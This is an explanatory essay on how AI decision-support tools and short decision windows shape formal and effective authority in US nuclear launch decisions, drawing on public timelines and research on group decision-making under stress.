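# AI decision support in time-critical military decisions and the concentration of authority

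## Decision windows, authority and decision support

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to sort information, assess a situation or recommend actions that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces now use such software to plan attacks and choose targets, and simpler rule-based programs have helped to detect missile launches for decades. The software bears on an old problem in military command, which is that some decisions allow almost no time for consultation. A government that learns of an approaching missile may not have time to convene its cabinet, hear objections and question its intelligence services before the missile lands. Someone must then decide with the people and information at hand, unless the decision was made in advance.

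The decision window is the time between learning of a threat and the last moment at which a given response is still possible. Its length depends on the threat and on which responses a government wants to keep open. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that a US president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to fire land-based missiles after sensors detect a nuclear attack and before the warheads land, an option called launch under attack. A president willing to respond with submarine-based missiles, which might survive the attack, can wait. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) gives a range from minutes for launch on warning to days or weeks in other crises.

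Within the decision window, officers must assess the warning and reach the leader, and crews must carry out the order. Only the remaining time is available for deliberation. If five advisers share ten minutes equally, each has two minutes, and there is no time for the briefing.

### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to give an order. Effective authority is actual influence over what is decided, whoever signs the order. Economists have worked out how the two come apart. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects that neither understands at the start. (Their "real" authority is effective authority.) Each makes an effort to learn which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who has learned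 enough picks her own favourite and can overrule the subordinate. A superior who has learned nothing accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice of her own might turn out worse. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*

although the superior holds the right to decide throughout.

Urgency lowers *E*, the probability that the superior learns the facts. If the subordinate learns them 50 percent of the time and the superior, given a week, learns them 80 percent of the time, the subordinate's proposal decides the outcome in 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of cases. If the superior has less time and learns the facts only 20 percent of the time, that figure rises to 40 percent. The model implies a somewhat larger increase, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often tries harder to learn the facts.

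There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this model to war. When time is short, the subordinate may know no more than the superior. And in the model, doing nothing is a safe default, which a leader warned of incoming missiles may not believe. Still, the people who watch the sensors see the evidence first, and a leader with only minutes to decide has little chance to learn what they know.

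American nuclear command involves both kinds of authority. The president has sole authority, meaning that only the president can order nuclear use and needs nobody's consent. The Congressional Research Service explains that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers have a duty to follow legal orders, and doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a launch. He therefore had no formal share in the decision. Yet in the emergency conference that follows a warning, the chairman, the secretary of defense and other military leaders explain the options and assess the possible attack for the president, who learns about it largely from them.

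### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, procedures and links that carry warnings up and orders down. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that NC3 in the United States includes about 250 ground, space and airborne systems. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, which is the means of exercising it.

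Those means must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Specialists call the conflict between these demands the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one often weakens the other. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives two examples. Authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons shortens the response to an attack, but it leaves fewer layers of approval between an error and a launch. Strict oversight guards against unwanted use, but every check takes up part of the decision window and gives an enemy a better chance of destroying the arsenal or killing the leadership before anyone can respond.

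In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers find the same conflict in the locks on the weapons. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops someone who has a weapon from using it without the code. A commander who must be able to fire after losing all contact with the capital cannot depend on a code that only the capital holds, so he needs everything that a legitimate launch order requires. But then he can also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everybody below him, and the main safeguard left is his own integrity.

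Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand. Even a perfectly obedient officer may judge differently from an elected leader. The officer may want to use nuclear weapons to save his forces, while the leader would accept the loss of those forces to keep the war from growing.

### Where a decision goes when time is short

When a decision window is too short for the usual consultation, the decision can move up to one leader, move down to commanders or operators, or be made in advance through standing orders and automatic rules.

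Sole authority over nuclear launch is a clear example of a decision moving up the chain of command. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by the Congressional Research Service, described the American launch system as "designed for speed and decisiveness" and unsuited to debate. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, puts speed first among the arguments for a single decider and takes it seriously for countries that could lose their weapons by hesitating. Speed is only part of the explanation, however. Wellerstein notes that in the early decades of the nuclear age, Americans also saw giving the decision to one civilian as a check on generals who might be more willing to use the bomb.

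A decision moves down when, for example, a warship's captain sees an incoming missile and shoots at it without calling the fleet commander. The argument for this is that the person on the spot sees most. Dave Deptula, a retired US Air Force general whom Feaver and Geers quote, recommended giving the authority to engage to those "closest to the problem". Nuclear states are warier, but none can avoid delegating entirely, since leaders do not launch missiles themselves. Arceneaux therefore sorts states by whether they hand over the ability to use the weapons in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. He thinks late delegation is the safest for crisis stability but weakens a state's ability to answer a first strike.

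The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has deployed on ships since 1980, shows how human decisions can be moved earlier. As *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes, a person normally controls the gun directly. If more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than any human could. People exercise their judgment beforehand, when the commander permits the weapon's use and the operator switches modes. The Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons allowed human-supervised systems of this type to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not to select people as targets. Before long-distance communication, naval captains similarly sailed with written orders on what to do while out of reach.

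Predelegation gives commanders permission in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. It moves a decision both down the chain of command and earlier in time. President Eisenhower's authorisation of May 1957 applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a specific decision by the president or a stand-in. The president set the conditions beforehand, and a commander would judge on the day whether they held. Feaver and Geers note that such instructions are hard to draft because they must be specific enough to bind the commander and flexible enough for unforeseen events.

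These movements affect the number of people involved in different ways. Authority becomes more concentrated when fewer people's agreement or judgment affects the decision. Moving a decision up to one leader usually has that effect. The effect of moving it down is harder to classify. If a president allows five commanders to act on their own, six people can start a nuclear war where one could before, but each launch still needs only one person's judgment. Rules written in advance can draw on ministers, lawyers and engineers over many months, far more people than could take part in a ten-minute call. But those people are judging an attack they can only imagine, and when a real one comes, there may be nobody with the time or the right to reconsider.

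### Whether a human decides, and how many

Most public debate about machines and force describes humans as *in*, *on* or *out of* the loop. A human *in* the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can stop it. When humans are *out of* the loop, the system acts without anyone's approval or supervision.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" can overlap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches them to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, and describes one weapon that fits both. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. The labels therefore depend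 on how people use a machine as well as on what it can do. Horowitz, whose former Pentagon office rewrote the policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would stop using the loop terms for conventional weapons. He thinks they suggest a continuous supervision that ordinary guided missiles never had, and he prefers to ask whether an accountable person made an informed decision to use force.

Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where US policy since 2022 has promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, repeated the promise in 2025 (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*).

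Under a promise of this kind, a human must decide, but the number of humans is left open. A president who orders a launch alone after a six-minute call fully complies with the policy, and so would a committee of nine that had to agree. Similarly, an automatic response could follow rules that one general wrote in an afternoon or that a parliament debated for a year. Wellerstein asks whether the authority should rest with one person or many, and he treats this question separately from delegation and civilian control. He observes that civilian control does not require a single civilian, since a state could require two to agree.

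### How a tool can shift authority without taking it

AI decision support makes the separation harder to see because it leaves a person in the deciding role. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that the software can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict events such as enemy troop movements, and recommend actions. They contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A false identification by such a weapon can lead straight to a lethal strike. With decision support, a false identification causes harm only if a person acts on it. That person is a safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, can reduce the person to a passive approver.

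Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, place the problem earlier still. By the time a human formally authorises force, they argue, the software has already framed the choice. They also object that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not extend to decision support. (A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.)

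A hypothetical missile-warning example shows how much effect such framing can have. According to Mishra and Reiner, existing early-warning systems use rule-based software to identify launches from sensor data and pass the detections to human operators for validation. In the example, a newer version scores each suspicious heat signature from 0 to 100 and alerts the operators once the score reaches 70. A real missile scores 50 after one minute of flight, 70 after two and 90 after four. Engineers could give the president another minute by lowering the threshold to 50, but the operators would face more false alarms. Raising it to 90 would make false alarms rare but delay news of a real attack by two minutes.

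Formal authority is the same wherever the alert threshold is set. Operators validate the alert, advisers brief the president, and only the president can order a launch. But whoever chose the threshold has determined which events they hear about and how much of the decision window remains when they do.

Whether this concentrates authority depends on what the threshold replaced and on who sets it. If crews at a dozen stations used to judge for themselves which signals to report, one number now replaces their separate judgments, and a mistake in it misleads all the stations at once. If a board of officers, scientists and civilian officials sets the number, explains it to those who rely on it and reviews it after each false alarm, more people may contribute to the warning than before. Detectors needed thresholds long before AI, so the power to set them is not new. According to Shanahan, AI adds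 the danger that leaders may not know it has shaped their picture of events, and that in a real crisis they may have no time to ask.

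## From missile warning to launch order

In an American launch under attack, a warning passes from sensors and analysts through commanders to the president, whose order then goes to the crews who fire the missiles. The government describes these steps in public but says little about how long they take. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, describes the worst case only as "a limited number of minutes". More exact figures come from outside government. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline for an attack with Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who co-founded Global Zero, a movement to abolish nuclear weapons.

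### Detection and assessment

Infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine. Blair puts detection at about one minute after launch. The data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, and to the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. By the fourth minute, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must tell their commanders whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

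According to Chambers and colleagues, the teams' analysts consider the sensor data and also judge whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. The rules also require confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Radar takes longer, however. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle estimates that ground-based radars would detect land-based missiles about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. By then, on Blair's timeline, the president has already heard the options. The conference with the president can therefore begin on satellite data alone, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president might order a launch before radar data is available.

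The warning teams can stop the process by reporting that they see no threat, and past false alarms ended before any president had to decide.

### The emergency conference

Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, told Knight-Boyle that officers on the conference normally try to confirm what is happening first, then bring in more senior people, and add the president last. Many such calls end before the president joins because the participants conclude that the warning was false. In a massive surprise attack, however, the head of Strategic Command or the officer in charge of the war room would probably bring in the president immediately. Blair allows until the ninth minute to reach the president and whichever advisers are available.

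By Blair's count, eleven advisers and commanders should join the call, including the secretaries of defense and state, the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or his deputy. They speak only if the president asks for their views. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and real missile incidents over the previous decade, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

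That officer has unusual influence even when everybody joins, because much of what the president knows comes from this one subordinate. The commander describes the threat, presents the options and their consequences (mainly the number of Russian civilians they would kill) and recommends one. Blair's timeline allows one minute for this briefing, and he writes that it can shrink to 30 seconds. The commander's staff also helped assess the warning and wrote the strike plans.

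Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference, which the war room manages. Advisers can still object but have no veto. The president may choose an option, ask for more advice or decide to wait.

### The order and the crews

A president who chooses to strike must prove their identity with a code on a plastic card known as the biscuit. This code only confirms identity. The war room and its backup command centers hold the codes that the crews need to launch. War room staff put those codes into a message of about 150 characters, together with the chosen plan and the launch time. Knight-Boyle estimates that the message could go out one minute after the president gives the order.

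The crews confirm that the order is genuine by comparing the codes in the message with codes in their safes. They cannot learn from the codes whether the warning was true or whether the president considered it carefully.

Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of 50, each controlled by five crews of two officers. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough to launch the squadron's missiles, so stopping a launch would take refusals from four crews. On a submarine, the captain and three other officers reportedly all have to take part, which suggests that one refusal could stop a launch from that submarine. Nobody can recall either kind of missile after launch.

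Of the people between the president and the crews, the officers in the war room are the most likely to interrupt an order, because they have to turn it into a message. Strategic Command normally receives the message at the same time as the crews. Its commander could try to cancel the launch, but Blair thinks the cancellation would almost certainly arrive too late.

### How much consultation fits

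The table below gives times in minutes after the enemy launch. The column for a land-based missile follows Blair's timeline. No comparable public timeline exists for a missile fired from a submarine close to the American coast, so the times in that column are calculated. The first four minutes are Blair's, and the later times are worked back from impact at minute 15, with one minute allowed for sending the order, two for the crews to act on it and five for all the American land-based missiles to leave their silos.

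| Step | Land-based missile from Russia | Submarine missile from close range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 | Outside estimate |
| Warning teams give a first assessment | 4 | 4 | Outside estimate |
| Officers reach the president | 4–9 | After 4 | Outside estimate |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | Before 7 | Outside estimate; calculation |
| Radars confirm the attack | From about 10 | Depends on launch point | Outside estimate |
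| President must decide | By 17 | By 7 | Outside estimate; calculation |
| War room sends the order | 18–20 (fastest estimate: 1 minute's work) | By 8 | Outside estimate; calculation |
| First US land-based missiles fire | 22 (2 minutes after the order reaches crews) | By 10 | Outside estimate; calculation |
| Last US land-based missiles fire | 27 | 15 | Outside estimate; calculation |
| Enemy warheads land | 27–30 | About 15 | Official: about 30, or half that from close range |

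Only the flight times have an official source, the Congressional Research Service. Its figure of less than ten minutes for the president comes from unnamed analysts. The outside estimates are not all independent, since Knight-Boyle takes the two-minute figure for land-based missiles from Blair. Estimates made separately disagree on how long the president would have to weigh the options. A timeline published by NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives "at best 2-3 minutes", while Blair's gives seven.

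Suppose a round of consultation is one question from the president and one answer from each adviser, and everybody speaks for 30 seconds. With three advisers, a round takes two minutes, and three rounds fit into Blair's seven minutes. With all eleven, a round takes six minutes, and only one fits. An adviser who thought a colleague had made a mistake would then have no turn to correct it. NTI's figures leave time for one round with three advisers and none with eleven.

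The submarine case is even harder. At most three minutes remain after the first assessment, including the time needed to call and brief the president. If the call and briefing took a minute and a half, the president could ask one question and hear two answers. If officers did not reach the president until the ninth minute, it would already be too late to fire all the land-based missiles.

This calculation probably overstates the danger to the silos, which lie in the country's interior. A missile that reaches Washington from the nearby ocean in 15 minutes would take longer to reach Montana. It could still kill the president or destroy command centers within those 15 minutes.

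### The option menu

Nobody could design a nuclear strike in seven minutes, so planners do it years ahead. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, and military planners choose targets and match weapons to them by explosive power, range and accuracy. Lawyers check the plans against the laws of war. The resulting strike options go into the Black Book, which a military aide carries in a briefcase near the president. Strategic Command keeps the plans current, so if Russia dismantled some of its missile silos, for example, planners would remove them from the target list.

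The book used to be much heavier. Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision, and the military reduced it to a simple list that one of Bill Clinton's aides compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

A short list of strike options saves the president time because planners have already made most of the choices. If an enemy has ten groups of targets and a strike can hit or spare each one, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, including the one that spares them all. If planners put five on the list, they have left off the other 1,019 before the crisis begins. The president still decides which of the five to order, or whether to order any.

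Like other rules written in advance, the menu gives officials and lawyers a share of effective authority before the crisis. The president may have little influence on it, because a new president can keep a predecessor's guidance.

A president who dislikes every option on the list can ask Strategic Command for another. Former officials told Knight-Boyle that planners can put together a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one that uses hundreds of weapons for new purposes. Even the small plan needs legal review. Blair estimates that a new option takes hours to days, while a prepared one takes minutes. The president therefore depends most on the prepared options when time is shortest. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to update and rank targets as intelligence arrives. That could make new options available sooner, but it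 would also leave more of the choice to software when few people could check it.

Analysts disagree about whether the procedure pushes presidents toward a launch. Blair calls the pressure "jamming" the president and says that exercises still rehearse it. He quotes Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that Cold War planners had "powerfully biased the president's decision process" toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Chambers and colleagues reject the idea that the process carries a president from warning to launch. They point out that a president can always wait, that the scripts for these conferences have become more conversational, and that training now gives less weight to a massive attack. Their evidence includes 33 interviews with current and former officials, who know the system but also helped to run it. Both accounts may be right, since a president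 can be free to wait and still face people who have practised getting an answer in six minutes.

### Who wakes whom

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that a president might decide on nuclear use either when the military wakes up the president or when the president wakes up the military (Duke Today, 2017). In the first case, an attack seems to be on its way and the missiles' flight time limits the discussion, while in the second there is no such deadline.

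In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), chairman Bob Corker said that the president alone can order a nuclear strike, "whether we are responding to a nuclear attack or not". Benjamin Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, accepted that a missile's 30-minute flight leaves no time to convene Congress, but he thought that a growing conflict with a small nuclear power such as North Korea might well allow time for it. The need for speed therefore supports sole authority only for responding to an incoming attack, and giving the president the same power over a first strike when there is time to consult Congress requires a different argument.

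Defenders of the system reply that the extra time would act as a check. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called him without warning, he would have asked his own operations center what was going on, and then asked the president what vital interest was at stake. The officers in the war room could do the same and call in senior advisers. PBS reported that when Cardin asked whether the military could disobey the president, Kehler said it must refuse an illegal order. Feaver expected that a president would need many people to cooperate and that their questions would slow things down. His written testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), ranks people above both equipment and rules in importance for nuclear command.

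Blair has less faith in the people. The war room can send an order straight to the crews, and he estimates that up to 400 land-based missiles could be in the air within five minutes of the president's command. Military training encourages obedience to civilian leaders, and the generals who promised to refuse illegal orders said little about which orders they would consider illegal. The one delay he mentions is that submarines would surface to confirm an order that came without any earlier alert.

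The two sides disagree about what officers would do, and public evidence cannot settle the question. When a decision is not urgent, consultation depends on officers asking questions and the president being willing to answer them.

Some cases do not fit neatly into Feaver's distinction. If an enemy used one nuclear weapon in a regional war, a president might feel pressure to respond within hours or days but would face no definite deadline, according to Chambers and colleagues. If intelligence suggested that North Korea was about to launch, the military would be waking the president, perhaps with only minutes left to act, but an American strike would still be the first use of nuclear weapons.

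### Why silos set the deadline

The pressure to fire weapons before an enemy destroys them is nicknamed "use them or lose them". According to Chambers and colleagues, it arises only when the United States has warning that some of its weapons are in danger, cannot move them to safety, and can still order and carry out a strike with them in time. Missiles in silos meet all three conditions, because satellites can detect the attack coming, the silos cannot move, and the crews can fire within minutes. Bombers can leave their bases if the warning comes early enough. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and a threatened one could take steps to protect itself.

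The pressure to launch before an attack arrives depends on what would survive it. Each American land-based missile now carries one warhead. If an attack threatened 20 out of 400 missiles, a president who waited would still have 380, plus the submarines and any surviving bombers, so there would be little reason to hurry. Chambers and colleagues think the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. Even then, the submarines would remain. Blair estimates that the two submarines typically ready to fire in the Pacific could together launch about 200 warheads.

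Submarines are slower to fire. Knight-Boyle and Blair both give about 15 minutes from order to launch, and the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis gives 12. But submarines do not have to fire before the enemy's warheads land. In Blair's timeline of a launch under attack, the American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already exploded. A president who relied on submarines could spend the enemy missiles' whole flight time, and much longer, finding out what had happened.

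Defenders of prompt launch usually argue that it makes a surprise attack less attractive. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russian planners are less likely to attack if they cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos. This is a reason to have the option, but the deterrent can work without a president using it. Several administrations have said that they do not rely on launching under attack. Blair answers that the military never accepted waiting as a practical plan, whatever the official policy.

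Submarines do not remove every reason to hurry, because their crews still need an order. A president who expected to die within minutes, or to lose contact with the forces, might want to give that order while it was still possible. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection altogether, which would leave the president no warning. Airborne command posts and the law of presidential succession exist partly because a president might be killed or cut off. If the president dies, a successor can still give the order, and the submarines can wait for it.

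## What pressure does to authority in groups

American procedure gives the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch before any crisis begins. Most organisations have no such rule, so researchers can observe what happens to authority in them in an emergency. Their findings are relevant to nuclear command because the president can still choose whether to take advice from everyone on the emergency call, or from no one.

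### The centralization thesis

The centralization thesis is the claim that organisations in crisis move decisions to fewer and more senior people. The political scientist Charles Hermann gave it an early and influential form in a 1963 article that Boin (2008) reprints in *Crisis Management*. Hermann defined a crisis as a surprise that threatens something the organisation values highly and leaves little time to respond. He expected crises to cause a "contraction of authority", which could mean that decisions go to more senior people, that fewer people take part at any level, or that the same people have to decide more often. These changes do not all concentrate authority. A decision that passes from one colonel to one general is still made by one person, and an official who signs twice as many orders has not taken anyone else's place.

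Hermann's mechanism starts when subordinates pass problems up. He cites the sociologist Morris Janowitz, who observed that as a military situation becomes a crisis, officers can more easily claim that a new problem is outside their jurisdiction and needs orders from above. The few people who now decide come under more stress and gather information through fewer channels, each of which may carry more than they can absorb. They also hear less about the results of their decisions, so they notice mistakes more slowly.

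Some of Hermann's most useful evidence came from Dean Pruitt's 1961 study of the US State Department. Problems that posed more danger to American objectives required a higher-ranking official's approval and more coordination with colleagues. When time pressure increased, however, officials consulted fewer people. Hermann offered such findings as illustrations and left the proof to later research.

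### Threat and habit

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, made a similar prediction about groups under threat, whether or not they face a deadline. Amabile and Conti (1999) summarise threat in this theory as an outside event or circumstance from which people expect harm to their vital interests. Staw and colleagues argue that threatened groups take in less information, through fewer channels, and that influence passes to fewer and more senior members. Both changes push the group toward the response it has learned best.

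A well-learned response helps if the threat is the one people trained for. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) warns that the same response can do harm in a new or very large crisis. In missile warning, the well-learned response would be the rehearsed conference with its list of strike options, which suits a real attack much better than an unfamiliar sensor fault.

Staw and colleagues built the theory by reviewing earlier research and collected no new data. Four decades later, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that researchers often cite the theory without keeping to its assumptions and have developed it only to a limited extent. They call for research on which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. Without that research, the theory is a weak basis for predicting what a particular government would do.

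### Crises that did not centralize

'T Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) re-examined the thesis thirty years after Hermann, in an article also in Boin's collection. They accepted that a few leaders and their closest advisers often run international crises, but much of the evidence came from studies of presidents, monarchs and their circles. When they looked at domestic emergencies and people in the field, they found several other patterns.

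Sometimes authority moved down. After an explosion damaged the Apollo 13 spacecraft, flight managers still hoped for a moon landing, while the astronauts had felt the jolt and understood the danger better. Ground control gradually gave the crew a larger role in bringing the ship home. In the Netherlands, a police commander who needed reinforcements during a riot was supposed to send a request through the mayor and the provincial governor to the Home Office, but commanders called other forces directly and got permission afterwards. Overloaded leaders also left decisions to others, as when Henry Kissinger handled much of the 1973 Middle East crisis because Richard Nixon was busy with the Watergate scandal. Governments can plan for decentralization too, and 't Hart and colleagues count nuclear predelegation as an example.

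In other crises, people with authority made no decision. Before the 1985 European Cup final at the Heizel Stadium in Brussels, British fans attacked a section full of Italian supporters, and 39 people died in the panic. The confrontation had escalated for 25 minutes. Police officers nearby saw that it was serious, but they had no orders for this situation, could not reach their commander, and were not allowed by the chain of command to contact anyone higher. Centralization was supposed to make the system effective, but the system left them unable to act. The Belgian interior minister later held back by choice, leaving officials at the stadium to decide whether to play the match.

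't Hart and colleagues suggest that an organisation's response to a crisis depends on time pressure, on its structure beforehand, and on whether one looks at its leaders or its people in the field. When time is short, they expect the leaders of a strict hierarchy to centralize further and people in the field to freeze. In a looser organisation, they expect leaders to give up some decisions or insist that another agency is responsible, and people in the field to improvise. If these hypotheses hold, nuclear command, which is a very strict hierarchy, would centralize at the top and might freeze below if orders stopped coming, which is the danger that predelegation addresses. However, the researchers chose cases that showed exceptions to centralization, so the cases prove that it is not inevitable but cannot show how often it fails to happen.

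### An experiment on rank and stress

Case studies cannot separate the effect of stress from everything else in a crisis. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tried to isolate it with 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student sat alone in a room and met his partner over closed-circuit television, but the partner was actually a man on videotape. He was introduced to some students as Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and to the others as Seaman Webster, who ranked below them.

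The pair then viewed 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and judged which pattern contained more white. The trainee gave a first answer, saw his partner's answer and made a final choice. Driskell and Salas had tested the slides beforehand to ensure neither answer was clearly right, and they arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. They measured how often the trainee kept his own answer after a disagreement.

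To create stress, the researchers told half of the trainee groups that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task. Warning signs and exhaust vents made this believable, but the researchers never released any gas. They also told these trainees that only their own final score would count as the team's score. In questionnaires afterwards, the stressed trainees reported more panic and excitement than the others.

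| Trainee's rank relative to partner | Kept own answer, no stress | Kept own answer, stress |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | .733 | .595 |
| Lower | .570 | .411 |

Under stress, both higher- and lower-ranked trainees became more willing to accept their partner's answer. The rate at which they kept their own answer fell by about 14 percentage points for higher-ranked trainees, compared with 16 for lower-ranked trainees, and Driskell and Salas found no sign that stress affected the two ranks differently (*p* = .79). The centralization thesis, applied to a small group, correctly predicts that subordinates defer more under stress, but it also predicts that leaders listen less, and the higher-ranked trainees listened more.

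The results for the higher-ranked trainees are the most relevant to a leader who decides alone. A subordinate's disagreement changed these trainees' final answer about 27 percent of the time without stress and about 40 percent of the time with it. Under stress, the subordinate gained effective authority even though their rank had not changed.

Rank still counted for as much under stress as without it. If a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked trainee had worked together, each changing his mind independently at the rates in the table, both would have settled on the superior's answer after 32 percent of disagreements without stress and 35 percent with it. They would have settled on the subordinate's answer after 15 percent without stress and 17 percent with it. In both cases, the superior would have prevailed about twice as often as the subordinate.

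Driskell and Salas offer two explanations. People who can't check an answer objectively compare it with other people's, and may do so more when a mistake would be serious. People with more responsibility may also want to share it. Both explanations could apply to a president judging an uncertain warning.

Every partner in the experiment stated an opinion on every slide, but in a real crisis a subordinate who defers may say nothing. Driskell and Salas describe a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take control. Even if stress makes leaders more willing to listen, they may hear less if it also makes subordinates less willing to speak.

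Group size may matter too. Someone with a single partner can consult only that person, while the head of a large organisation can choose among many people. Driskell and Salas think the head of a large organisation might still centralise authority and rely on a few trusted subordinates. A president is in both situations, heading a vast organisation while on a call with a few people.

### Why tear gas is not a deadline

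The threat of tear gas frightened the trainees but did not reduce the time they had. Stressed or not, they saw the partner's answer to every slide before making a final choice, and unlike a leader with minutes to decide, they lost nothing by considering it. The experiment therefore tested whether frightened people want advice, but not whether people can get it when they are in a hurry.

The trainees also could not remove the threat by performing well. Driskell and Salas contrast this with an aircraft emergency, in which the crew removes the danger by solving the problem, and they leave open whether groups would behave differently in that situation. A president who believes that missiles are coming is between these two cases, because a launch order cannot stop the warheads but can affect how many American missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land.

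*The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes a later test of who gains influence when a crisis team has both a leader and an expert. The test used 40 three-person teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as the most influential person when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. Threat-rigidity theory suggests that the leader would dominate in both cases. Most teams reached the correct choice whether or not the expert was competent.

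These teams could apparently tell good expertise from bad, but a president who has never worked through a real missile warning has little basis for judging the officer who explains it. The result also isn't evidence for or against spreading influence evenly, because a team that follows its expert may depend on one person's judgment as much as a team that follows its leader.

### Groups under time pressure

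Experiments that vary the time available give the centralization thesis more support. Many use the idea of *need for closure*, the wish to reach a definite answer and stop considering the question. Some people have more of it by temperament, and a deadline can produce it in anyone.

Pierro and colleagues (2003), in *Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure*, studied personality and time pressure as sources of the need for closure. They first compared groups whose members scored high or low on a personality measure of the need. In the high-scoring groups, control of the conversation was less equal, and members with an autocratic style talked more and had more influence. In a second experiment, they put some groups under time pressure and mapped the relations among members. In those groups, members differed more in how much they participated, how central they were to the discussion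 and how much prestige they had. Members thought that the most central people had the most influence on the decision.

The groups were informal, so this inequality did not come from an official hierarchy. Time pressure concentrated effective authority by giving people who already tended to dominate discussion a larger share of the limited time to speak.

*Motivated cognition and group interaction* (De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues, 1999) reports separate studies of time pressure and temperament. Groups of four students acted as a company committee dividing a cash reward among deserving employees. Under time pressure, they talked more about the task and made fewer friendly or supportive remarks. A second study found stronger pressure to conform and less equal participation, but it compared people with different temperaments and did not vary the deadline. Kruglanski and colleagues (2006),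 in *Groups as epistemic providers*, argue that need for closure encourages autocratic leadership and the rejection of dissenters, whether it comes from time pressure or temperament. If they are right, a hurried group may cut off the one adviser who doubts the warning even when there is time to listen.

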